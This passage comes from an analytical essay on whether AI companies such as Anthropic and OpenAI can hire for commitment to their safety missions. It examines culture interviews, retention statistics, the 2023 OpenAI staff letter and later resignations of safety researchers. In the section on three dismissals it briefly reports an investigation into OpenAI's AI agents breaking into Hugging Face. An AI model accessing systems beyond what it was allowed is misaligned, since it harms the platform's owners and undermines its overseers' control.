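None of this evidence compares the problems chosen by researchers with different motives, but MATS has most of the data to do it. It has a record of how each summer 2026 applicant ranked the risks, and in three or five years it can find out what its fellows are working on. Experts who hadn't seen the scores could then judge how important each fellow's problem was. If the claim about prioritization is right, fellows who scored high should be working on more important problems than equally skilled fellows who scored low.

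One MATS cohort would be too small. Mentors ranked only about 17 people from the lowest fifth of applicants, compared with about 64 from the highest, and not all of them received places. MATS would have to combine several years. It would also learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they had to find a problem without a mentor's help. The judges would need to come from different schools of thought, but Wentworth and his critics might disagree so much about which problems matter that any effect of the fellows' values would be hard to see.

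## Anthropic's culture interview

MATS asks applicants how they rank AI risks but selects mainly on research skill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, puts more weight on values, and one of its recruiters says it will turn down first-rate candidates who don't care about its mission. Anthropic is also a good case for examining the claim that recruits without shared values are swayed sooner by money, because few employers have ever offered their staff so much.

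### How the interview works

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says the company has had a culture interview "since day one". In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), she advises founders to write their values down, illustrate them with examples of behaviour, and assess candidates against them. She warns that interviewers otherwise end up hiring people they like or resemble. Her advice is a reasonable answer to the complaint that values screens reward familiarity, provided that interviewers test for the written values.

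Nick Lewis, who runs recruitment for Anthropic's sales and marketing teams, described the process in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025). Every candidate takes the interview, whatever the job. Interviewers must have worked at Anthropic for at least 30 days and completed multi-stage training. Recruiters use Claude to draft questions and plan interviews, but not to make hiring decisions.

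The questions are known mostly from anonymous candidates and former staff. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that an employee nominated for the task conducts the interview and asks candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which may explain the difference. Two former employees said the question about shares had not always been part of the interview. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, indicate that some candidates were asked it in 2025.

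Huxiu's Chinese article *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026; roughly, "The trillion-dollar AI company that bans AI from its interviews") retells earlier reporting and adds details from candidates and a career coach. The interviewer can come from any department, so someone in marketing may judge an engineer. A low score ends the application even if the candidate has passed every technical round. The coach, Kevin Landucci, said interviewers keep asking what the candidate thought at the time, what they did, and how they see it now. He also said well-reasoned criticism of Anthropic counts in a candidate's favour.

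If the interviewer does have a veto, Anthropic treats value alignment as a requirement rather than just weighing it against skill. How much skill it gives up this way depends on how many candidates fail the interview, and neither Lewis nor the anonymous accounts give a number.

The values in question go beyond concern about one company's product. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants that staff try to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". This is close to longtermism, although many people who have never heard the word would agree with it.

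### From forty colleagues to a public company

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, which has financial ties to the company.

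Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, when about forty people worked in the San Francisco office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls a colleague saying over lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Vendrov also recalls that the company once brought in a sushi chef for the evening, and a co-founder complained the next day that it set the wrong tone.

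Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked him whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on it. Vendrov reconstructed these scenes from memory and warns that they reflect a junior employee's experience over a few months.

Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by the end of 2026. It went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price. An estimated 598 employees, not counting founders, had stakes of more than $100 million each. These stakes pull up the average, so a typical recent recruit presumably had far less.

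*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, was concerned that this wealth was attracting new people who came for the money instead of the mission. In public he had sounded more confident. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) quotes him saying in February that everyone at the company had faith that their colleagues were "working for the right reason". He also said that he spent a third or more of his time on the company's culture. Amodei may have changed his mind by August, or he may have been thinking of different people, since applicants in the summer of 2026 could read about the coming flotation, whereas joining in 2022 meant taking a gamble on a small company.

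Fast growth also means that recent recruits can soon be choosing the next ones, since Anthropic is adding thousands of people and an interviewer needs only 30 days' tenure. If a few careerists get through and become interviewers, they may see nothing wrong with candidates like themselves. Nomination and training should limit this, but Anthropic would have to compare the decisions of newer and longer-serving interviewers to know whether they do.

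The kinds of jobs have changed too. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies in August 2026, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. SignalFire (2026) found that the leading AI companies now resemble big technology companies in the share of their staff who work in sales, marketing and design. The usual case for hiring for value alignment is weaker in sales, because a manager can easily count what a salesperson sells. However, a large sales force could lobby inside the company against any safety decision that reduces revenue, which is a reason to ask sales candidates how they would respond to such decisions.

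### What the retention figures measure

The most widely quoted evidence for Anthropic's approach is that 80% of its employees stay for two years. The figure comes from a report on technology jobs by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that also helps start-ups recruit. SignalFire looked at people who had joined at least two years earlier and calculated what share were still there at the end of their second year. Google DeepMind kept 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

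Press reports sometimes misstated which employees the 80% retention figure covers. Fortune (2025) described it as the rate for "employees hired over the last two years", which would have included Anthropic's period of rapid growth. The figure actually covers earlier recruits, who joined between 2021 and early 2023 according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Huxiu still quoted it in June 2026, when the company had more than 3,000 employees. SignalFire's own 2026 report gives no newer retention figure for the AI companies. The 80% figure therefore can't show whether the interview keeps out the people Amodei is now worried about, because nearly all of them arrived later.

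Even for the early staff, the lead over Google DeepMind is tiny. If SignalFire had records for 200 of Anthropic's recruits, chance alone could easily move the figure by five points in either direction. The records come from LinkedIn, where people write their own employment histories and may be slow to update them. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger, but OpenAI also has a mission interview, so the gap can't be explained simply by whether a company asks about values. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping top engineers, and none of them is known for asking recruits about catastrophic risk.

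SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. The relative sizes of the companies could account for part of these ratios. If one company has 1,000 engineers and another has 200, and 2% of each group moves to the other company in a year, 20 people go one way and four go the other, a ratio of five to one, even though engineers at both companies are equally keen to switch. SignalFire doesn't mention a correction for size in its notes on its method. It acknowledges that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff made some of the movement predictable, and it suggests other attractions at Anthropic, including flexible working, autonomy for researchers, and the popularity of Claude among programmers.

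Rising share prices could also explain why employees stay. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $1 million, which she earns in equal parts over four years, and the price then rises fivefold. After two years she has earned shares worth $2.5 million and would give up another $2.5 million by leaving. She has a strong reason to stay even if she has never thought about existential risk. Axios reports that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a flotation, while others cared more about computing power or the freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

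Amodei's best example of loyalty has the same weakness. In 2025 Meta was offering some AI researchers packages of around $100 million, and he was proud of the Anthropic staff who turned them down. Refusing that much money is better evidence of commitment than anything a person can say in an interview. But someone who expected Anthropic's shares to soar, as they did, could have refused for selfish reasons. Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026) reports another of his stories, about two employees who left and came back within two weeks, apologizing, but it doesn't show how many others left and were happy elsewhere.

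Lewis credits the mission for the company's success in recruiting. According to the article that quotes him, candidates accept 88% of job offers for technical posts and 95% for sales and marketing. Only people who had already passed the interview received those offers, so the figures show that Anthropic was an attractive employer, but not whether the interview selected candidates any better than chance.

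Retention is an odd measure of commitment to a safety mission. An employee who cares about safety more than money ought to resign if she concludes that the company has become dangerous, whereas someone who joined for the shares would stay. A successful values screen could therefore lower retention exactly when values matter most. Josh Millet, who runs a company that sells hiring tests, says in The State of AI that values alignment predicts both who stays and who speaks up when doing so hurts their own interests, but those two behaviours can easily conflict.

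The IPO may produce better evidence, because once employees can sell their shares, many will no longer need the salary, and money will explain less about why they stay. Anthropic could compare departures among people who did well in the culture interview and those who barely passed, adjusting for how much unvested stock each group had. It would also need to know why people left.

### What candidates can rehearse

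A question about losing money is easy to answer insincerely. Candidates who care only about their shares can say they would accept a fall to zero, and unless the interviewer sees through them, they do as well as candidates who mean it. Honest candidates may even do worse. One person wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is an anonymous post by someone guessing at another person's reaction, but few people would be happy to lose their savings, and a willingness to say so is arguably a good sign in a colleague.

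Companies now sell preparation for the interview, and some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded one such company, justified the expense by saying that a successful candidate's pay might rise by $200,000. On those figures, coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points. Exponent, another firm that prepares candidates, tells readers of its culture interview guide to expect questions about moral conflicts at work and decisions they would now handle differently.

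The follow-up questions should make bluffing harder, since a candidate who has invented a moral struggle has to keep inventing details. According to Huxiu, Anthropic also bans AI from all five interview rounds, which prevents candidates from generating answers on the spot. But candidates can rehearse follow-ups with a coach. Landucci advises clients to show real discomfort and to pick a dilemma, such as a disputed decision about users' data, that would make a person hesitate but doesn't threaten the company's foundations. Candidates who know that criticizing Anthropic earns credit can prepare criticism too.

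Training interviewers probably helps. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues, which Millet cites, found that structured interviews, in which candidates get the same questions and interviewers score them consistently, predict job performance better than unstructured ones. Anthropic's interview seems to fall in between, with trained interviewers but only suggested questions. A fully scripted version would be fairer and easier to evaluate, but candidates could also memorize answers more easily.

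The effect of coaching depends on who applies. In the following invented example, 100 people reach the culture interview, and 90% of those committed to the mission pass. Coaching raises the pass rate for uncommitted candidates from 30% to 60%.

| Committed candidates out of 100 | Uncommitted candidates who pass | Share of successful candidates who are committed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 75% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |
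| 20 | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 60% | 27% |

Here, a less committed group of applicants reduces the share of committed hires more than coaching does. The same interview that once produced a mostly committed staff produces a mostly uncommitted one when people learn that the job makes employees rich. In the Zambian experiment, the most able applicants were just as committed as before when the government advertised a career, and one likely reason is that they could have earned more elsewhere. Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, plus shares, for senior software engineers in August 2026, so few of its applicants are giving up higher pay elsewhere.

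An employer could instead ask for something that is costly to fake. The pledge that the recruiter put to Vendrov is an example, since giving away two-thirds of a $40 million stake would cost nearly $27 million. The test is still imperfect, because a person interested only in money would accept the remaining $13 million if no other employer offered as much. According to Mills's source, Anthropic also refuses to negotiate pay, which may put off some candidates who are mainly comparing offers. Amodei defends equal treatment as fair, saying that a person shouldn't earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick them.

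The interview may also reject people who do care. Huxiu describes a researcher who talked about specific, present-day risks, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The interviewer kept asking questions, cut in whenever an answer stopped adding anything new, and apparently found these concerns superficial. The researcher failed the interview. The account comes from the disappointed candidate, who may have failed for another reason, such as rambling. If it is accurate, the interviewer was testing whether the researcher ranked risks as Anthropic does. A company worried about catastrophe has some reason to want the people who choose its research to share its ranking, but much less reason to require this of everybody, especially since the harm chatbots do now is easier to observe than a future catastrophe and could show the company how its safeguards fail.

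### Whether belief restrains the company

In the question about shares, Anthropic's leaders have already decided to put safety first, and the candidate only has to accept the loss. It would be harder if the leaders decided to carry on and an employee thought they should stop. Someone devoted to the company might handle the first situation well and the second badly. Interviewers are reportedly interested in criticism of Anthropic, which partly tests for this, but raising a thoughtful objection in an interview is very different from opposing one's manager before a product launch.

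There is some evidence that the mission restrains Anthropic. The company refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Amodei says the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mills points out that the net cost is hard to establish, since Claude became the most downloaded app in America after the dispute with the military. The founders and senior managers made these decisions, so these examples don't show that screening thousands of other employees made any difference, though it may have assured the leaders that staff would support them.

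Other evidence suggests that a mission can make commercial choices easier to justify. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its models beyond a certain capability level unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, citing competition and the lack of regulation. This reasoning is coherent for someone who believes the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading companies, since a pledge that makes it fall behind would defeat its own purpose. But the same belief can justify almost anything that keeps the company in front. Employees who hold it have a reason to defend the change as a safety measure, while an employee with no view about the mission might call it a business decision.

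Vendrov's memoir describes how this can feel to an employee. He had expected to help decide how the company would put its technology to good use, but found it working on customer support to earn revenue, which would help it raise money, train larger models and do more research. He also doubted that its alignment methods would work on much more capable systems. His colleagues were brilliant and the leaders took criticism well, yet he could never win the argument, so he decided he needed to work harder and find better evidence. His colleagues may have been right. But a newcomer arguing with people who have spent years refining the case for the company will usually lose whether or not those people are right, and a newcomer who shares their basic assumptions has fewer grounds for disagreeing.

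Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that the company was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. Two months later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters demanding a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. If the culture interview is as universal as Anthropic says, Coxon passed it. His departure before the flotation suggests that the interview can admit people who put their beliefs ahead of their careers, though how much money he gave up is unclear. It also shows that such people may conclude that the mission requires them to oppose the company. One resignation among thousands of employees can't show how many others hold either conviction.

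Some of Anthropic's former allies have criticized it more harshly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". A survey of researchers beyond his acquaintances might find something different. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company also told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This criticism is more relevant to hiring, because it suggests that an interview and a good deal of the chief executive's time were not enough to maintain that culture.

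An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by building AI carefully, succeeding commercially and making other companies compete on safety too. The company says it remains true to that vision. As part of this plan, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after about five such messages, a rival tires of them and often adopts the practice. If he is right, value-aligned recruits do some good before they start work by changing how other companies behave. However, recruits have an obvious reason to mention safety before salary when talking to a new boss, and Amodei doesn't separate the effect of these messages from other pressures on his rivals.

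### Whether concerned people should take the jobs

Because of the quarrel with Anthropic, people who worry about AI had to decide whether to work there. Critics argue that prosaic alignment, the attempt to make current kinds of AI system behave well, mainly helps companies release products sooner. They doubt that its methods will work on systems far more capable than people, and think it may prevent a minor disaster that would persuade governments to act. Defenders reply that what researchers are learning may carry over to such systems, and that a somewhat more advanced AI system, if people can use it safely, could speed up the rest of the work.

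Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that even people who accept the critics' view should take alignment jobs at AI companies. Many talented engineers want these jobs, so refusing one leaves the work to someone equally skilled who doesn't care about existential risk, without slowing the company down. A concerned researcher could steer toward problems that matter for more advanced systems, argue with colleagues, and resign publicly if necessary. Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world, and an outsider's announcement that they would never apply to Anthropic would be unlikely to get that much attention.

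A commenter replied that if equally good people are waiting to fill these posts, concerned people can safely do something else. The commenter doubted that this was the case and suspected that some alignment posts go unfilled or go to clearly weaker candidates, partly because the commenter knew people in such jobs who were unreliable or had long unproductive spells. But the commenter guessed that teams at METR and the advocacy group Encode reduced existential risk more per person than most company alignment teams did. Those organizations also had trouble finding staff and probably needed people who cared about the risk.

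Halberstadt replied that the replacement would be just as talented but would work on what the employer wanted, such as getting the current model ready for release. He also said his advice was for people like himself, whose alternative was an ordinary programming job. Suppose a concerned researcher would do 10 units of good in the company job and her replacement would do 7. Taking the job adds 3, which is worthwhile if she would otherwise write accounting software, but not if she could add 5 at METR.

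The argument also depends on whether interviews like Anthropic's work. If they reliably select people who care about existential risk, the replacement will care about it too, the 7 rises toward 10, and the researcher adds almost nothing by applying. Halberstadt's case is strongest at a company whose values screen is easy to fool. His advice does not apply to some committed people who join. Joe Carlsmith, for example, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was moving to help design Claude's character. He was giving up influential work leading research on AI at the movement's largest funder.

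Halberstadt admits that his reasoning also seems to justify taking jobs that make AI more powerful, since somebody else would fill those too. He thinks the difference is that such work is plainly harmful while prosaic alignment is borderline, but he has no precise rule for where to stop. The commenter also objected that most people on company alignment teams don't speak up forcefully, though a few do and seem to have great influence. Halberstadt recommends that anyone who joins first state publicly what would make them resign, so that friends can hold them to it. Vendrov might have found such a list useful in December 2022, when he thought the company was neglecting what mattered but couldn't win an argument about it.

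## OpenAI's recruitment and its mission interview

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but OpenAI hired differently. It began as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It recruited widely for talent and also employed a small group to work on keeping such systems under human control. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who worked there from 2022 to 2024, that this group had about 30 people. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, so about one in 25 employees belonged to the group.

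OpenAI had no separate interview about its mission until October 2026. In early 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had the final say on recruits. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he spent a third of his time on hiring and still approved every appointment. He may well have asked people why they wanted to join. But a company whose chief executive approves every hire will probably end up with staff who get on with him, and this mattered a good deal when the board fired Altman that November.

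### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It was the board of the original nonprofit, which controlled the business. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, had understood this structure as a way to resist pressure from investors. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony at the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's accusation that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. She said the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, who had been both chief scientist and a director, confirmed at the same trial that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected this description of himself.

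Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised on the Sunday to hire Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday, so nobody had to carry out the threat.

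When Altman was fired, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the offer was due to close in early December and the money had not yet arrived. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. The sale was back on once Altman returned, and Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion and possibly more.

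If that whole billion had gone to the 770 employees, each would have received $1.3 million on average. The average was probably lower because other shareholders could also sell, and early staff presumably held most of the shares. Even so, many employees stood to lose enough money to buy a house. Supporters of value-aligned hiring can reasonably cite this as a case of career incentives defeating a board that was trying to protect the mission.

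### Other reasons to sign

Money is enough to explain the letter, but there are several other explanations. One is that each signature gave other employees more reason to sign. Suppose an employee cared only about safety and thought the board was right. Once 600 of her colleagues had said they might go to Microsoft, staying meant working on safety at a company with hardly any engineers while the dangerous research continued elsewhere. She might decide to sign and follow the research. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever, who had as much reason as anybody not to sign, later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

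Employees were also under pressure. Only 23 people didn't sign the petition, and a returning chief executive could easily have found out who they were. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup". Fortune's columnist understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the petition. According to The Irish Times, colleagues pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. A junior engineer would have found such pressure harder to resist than Sutskever, a co-founder, did.

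Most of the staff had probably not seen Sutskever's memo. They knew that the board had abruptly removed a leader many of them liked, and in the letter they accused the directors of saying that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. An employee could lose confidence in the board for these reasons, without considering her shares.

Signing also carried little risk. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* shows that the signatories said only that they "may" resign. They had a job offer from Microsoft, and the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Threatening to resign therefore took less conviction than resigning without another job offer would have.

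The letter is therefore poor evidence about anyone's motives. Suppose 98% of employees who cared mainly about their careers signed it, along with 90% of those who cared mainly about the mission. We could then infer almost nothing from a signature and more from its absence, because the mission-minded employees would be five times as likely not to sign. But some of the 23 who didn't sign may have been on holiday.

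If Kokotajlo's count of about 30 people working on AGI safety already held that November, at least seven of them must have signed, because only 23 employees did not. That would mean concern about AI risk was not enough to make all of them side with the board.

The episode is more informative about power. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run an AI company without staff. OpenAI had hired highly talented people, who can always find other work, so their threat to leave was believable. A board that expects to overrule its chief executive for safety reasons therefore needs enough employees who would stay and keep the company running. This is perhaps the best argument for value-aligned hiring to be drawn from the letter, and it applies to engineers and payroll staff as much as to safety researchers.

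It isn't clear, though, what the company should have asked those employees when hiring them. The directors thought they were protecting the mission, and the staff accused them of having "undermined our mission and company". Someone who sincerely wanted AGI to benefit humanity could have taken either side, depending on whether they thought Altman made that more likely.

### The safety departures of 2024

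The people who worked on long-term safety behaved less like their colleagues over the following year. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and journalists reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left.

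Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the 30 people working on AGI safety were left by late August. He had resigned in April. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He also said that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks faced a chilling effect, and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He suspected that many of the others who left shared his reasons, but he couldn't speak for them.

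An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. This does not directly answer the complaint about priorities, which is hard to settle without knowing how much staff time and computing power each kind of work received.

Two later departures followed a similar course. Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish. He also said that people tend to dismiss warnings about AI from industry as hype. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company, so they seem to have parted on fairly good terms. It then disbanded his team. Rosie Campbell, one of its members, could have looked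 for another post at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. In a farewell message quoted in PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, she told colleagues that she could pursue the mission "more effectively externally".

Kokotajlo's numbers are approximate, and he gave them after leaving and falling out with the company's leaders. But Goldman names ten others who had gone, so a total of about 14 is plausible. SignalFire's two-year retention rate of 67% for OpenAI implies that about one in eight employees leaves in any eight months, so the group would have lost only about four people to ordinary turnover between January and August.

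However, the excess doesn't come from 14 separate judgements. When a team's leaders resign and the company breaks up the team, its members have ordinary reasons to look for other jobs, whatever they think about existential risk. Database engineers might have left just as fast in the same situation.

Not everyone who left OpenAI in 2024 made a financial sacrifice. Nobody seems to have published a full count of where they went, but several joined other AI companies. Leike went to Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, lists John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left that summer, as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer competitor. Researchers like these could follow their convictions and still be very well paid. The 2024 departures are therefore a weak test of whether committed people resist financial incentives for longer, though they do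 suggest that such people leave sooner when they think the work has gone wrong.

Career pressure can also work without anybody noticing it. Kokotajlo argued that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on "the incentives that the people are under", so staff at each leading company come to believe that humanity is better off if their own company wins the race. If he is right, looking for people who knowingly choose money over safety will miss most of the effect, because employees whose beliefs have shifted see no conflict between the two. A values interview can test what recruits believe when they apply, but not how their beliefs may change over the next several years among colleagues with shares in the company.

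### What resignations do to the company

When the people who object most strongly resign, fewer are left to object next time. Suppose that 30 employees would argue against a careless launch, and that each time they lose such an argument, a third of those remaining resign. After three defeats about nine are left, so the company faces much less opposition to its fourth launch, even though nobody has changed their mind. After enough resignations, a company that once recruited committed people can have much the same staff as one that never looked for them.

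When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, Brundage was worried at first, because OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he was reassured in part because so many colleagues had already raised the same concern. He thought keeping to the mission was ultimately a matter of culture. Such colleagues can protect the mission only while they stay, and by 2024 Brundage had left too.

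Researchers disagree about whether the losses mattered. In 2024, prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought that AGI was decades away and the danger exaggerated. If they were right, OpenAI lost some capable staff but little protection. Goldman notes, however, that researchers who worried about AGI had produced some of the most effective ways of controlling ordinary chatbots, for instance to stop them from writing malware. An employer that drives away people who mainly fear future AI may therefore also lose help with its current systems.

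People who leave can also gain influence elsewhere. Kokotajlo and another former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". Campbell testified for Musk's side in 2026 that the mission would be difficult to achieve without the kind of work her team had done. Other former employees objected publicly when OpenAI planned to change its corporate structure. OpenAI's reply mentioned that some of them now worked at Anthropic, and the group answered that none of the signatories did, Fortune reported. As the exchange shows, the public may discount criticism from someone who has moved to a competitor as readily as it discounts a company's own warnings.

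OpenAI still had many concerned employees in July 2026, when 394 of its staff were among the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Employees' political donations also suggest concern. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the donations were more in line with Anthropic's politics than with those of OpenAI's leaders. Donors and signatories are not a random sample of the staff, but a company that hires mainly for talent can evidently still employ hundreds of people who would like the option of going more slowly.

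About 5% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2026 statement, compared with 97% for the 2023 letter. These rates are not a fair test of whether staff sign more readily to protect their shares than to protect humanity, because the 2023 letter concerned an emergency at their own workplace and nearly all of them must have heard of it. Signing the 2026 statement did not take great courage, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too.

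### Three dismissals

Speaking up may have become riskier by the autumn. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and rejected the researchers' accusation that it was putting corporate interests before safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended the decision publicly and in an internal memo.

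In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the investigation had no precedent, so managers were making up the rules as it went along. Balesni says board members and senior executives knew he was coordinating with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

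Only the company knows all the evidence, and Balesni, Wang and Korbak have an obvious interest in their own version. But they have the kind of careers that a values screen is meant to find. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. They say that OpenAI's mission was central to their lives. People like this stay in close contact with colleagues at other organizations because they see safety as a shared project, and an employer worried about trade secrets may see that contact as disloyal.

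A company that recruits people for their commitment to a cause has to decide in advance how far those employees may pursue it with outsiders. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear written rules on this, which would help both the company and its staff. If staff must guess what is allowed, the cautious will stop talking to outside experts, and only the unusually brave or careless will continue.

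### The mission interview

In the same few days, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing a new hiring step. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* that the company began with applicants to its marketing and human resources teams. The interviewer comes from a different team, and OpenAI is creating a course to certify employees who want to conduct the interviews. Candidates discuss how they would contribute to the mission. The company wants to learn how they think, including their judgement and ability to weigh trade-offs. A representative said there was no right answer, and that scepticism and disagreement were welcome.

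OpenAI had earlier disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, which it created in September 2024 to promote the mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had moved the members to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, according to Data Phoenix. One could read the interview as a way to replace the team and reach more people. It could also cost less, since the interviewers already have other jobs.

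Unlike Anthropic's reported question about its shares falling to zero, this interview has no right answer. One applicant for a marketing job at OpenAI might think that AGI will cure diseases and that every month of delay means more deaths, while another might think AGI could be catastrophic and want the company to slow down. If both argue well and admit the weak points in their case, both should pass. OpenAI would then be choosing people who reason carefully about the mission, whatever they conclude, which is closer to professional hiring than to a test of belief.

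When OpenAI judges candidates on how they discuss trade-offs, they can't pass by memorizing the approved opinion, and the company keeps some of the disagreement that a stricter values screen would remove. But a clever applicant who mainly wants the money can also discuss trade-offs well. One software engineer reported an offer from OpenAI worth $935,000 a year, including $550,000 in shares.

Interviewers may prefer certain answers even if the company does not. They volunteer for the role, so they are probably keener on the mission than most employees, and may also be keener on OpenAI's way of pursuing it. The company could check for this by having several interviewers score the same written answers, some supportive and some critical but equally well argued, and seeing whether the supportive ones score higher.

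The interview also comes late. OpenAI had about 8,000 employees in October 2026, and at least 90% of them had joined after the crisis of 2023, even if everyone who was there at the time had stayed. If people who had passed the new interview filled all 830 posts OpenAI was advertising, they would make up only 9% of the enlarged workforce.

### How it compares with Amazon's bar raisers

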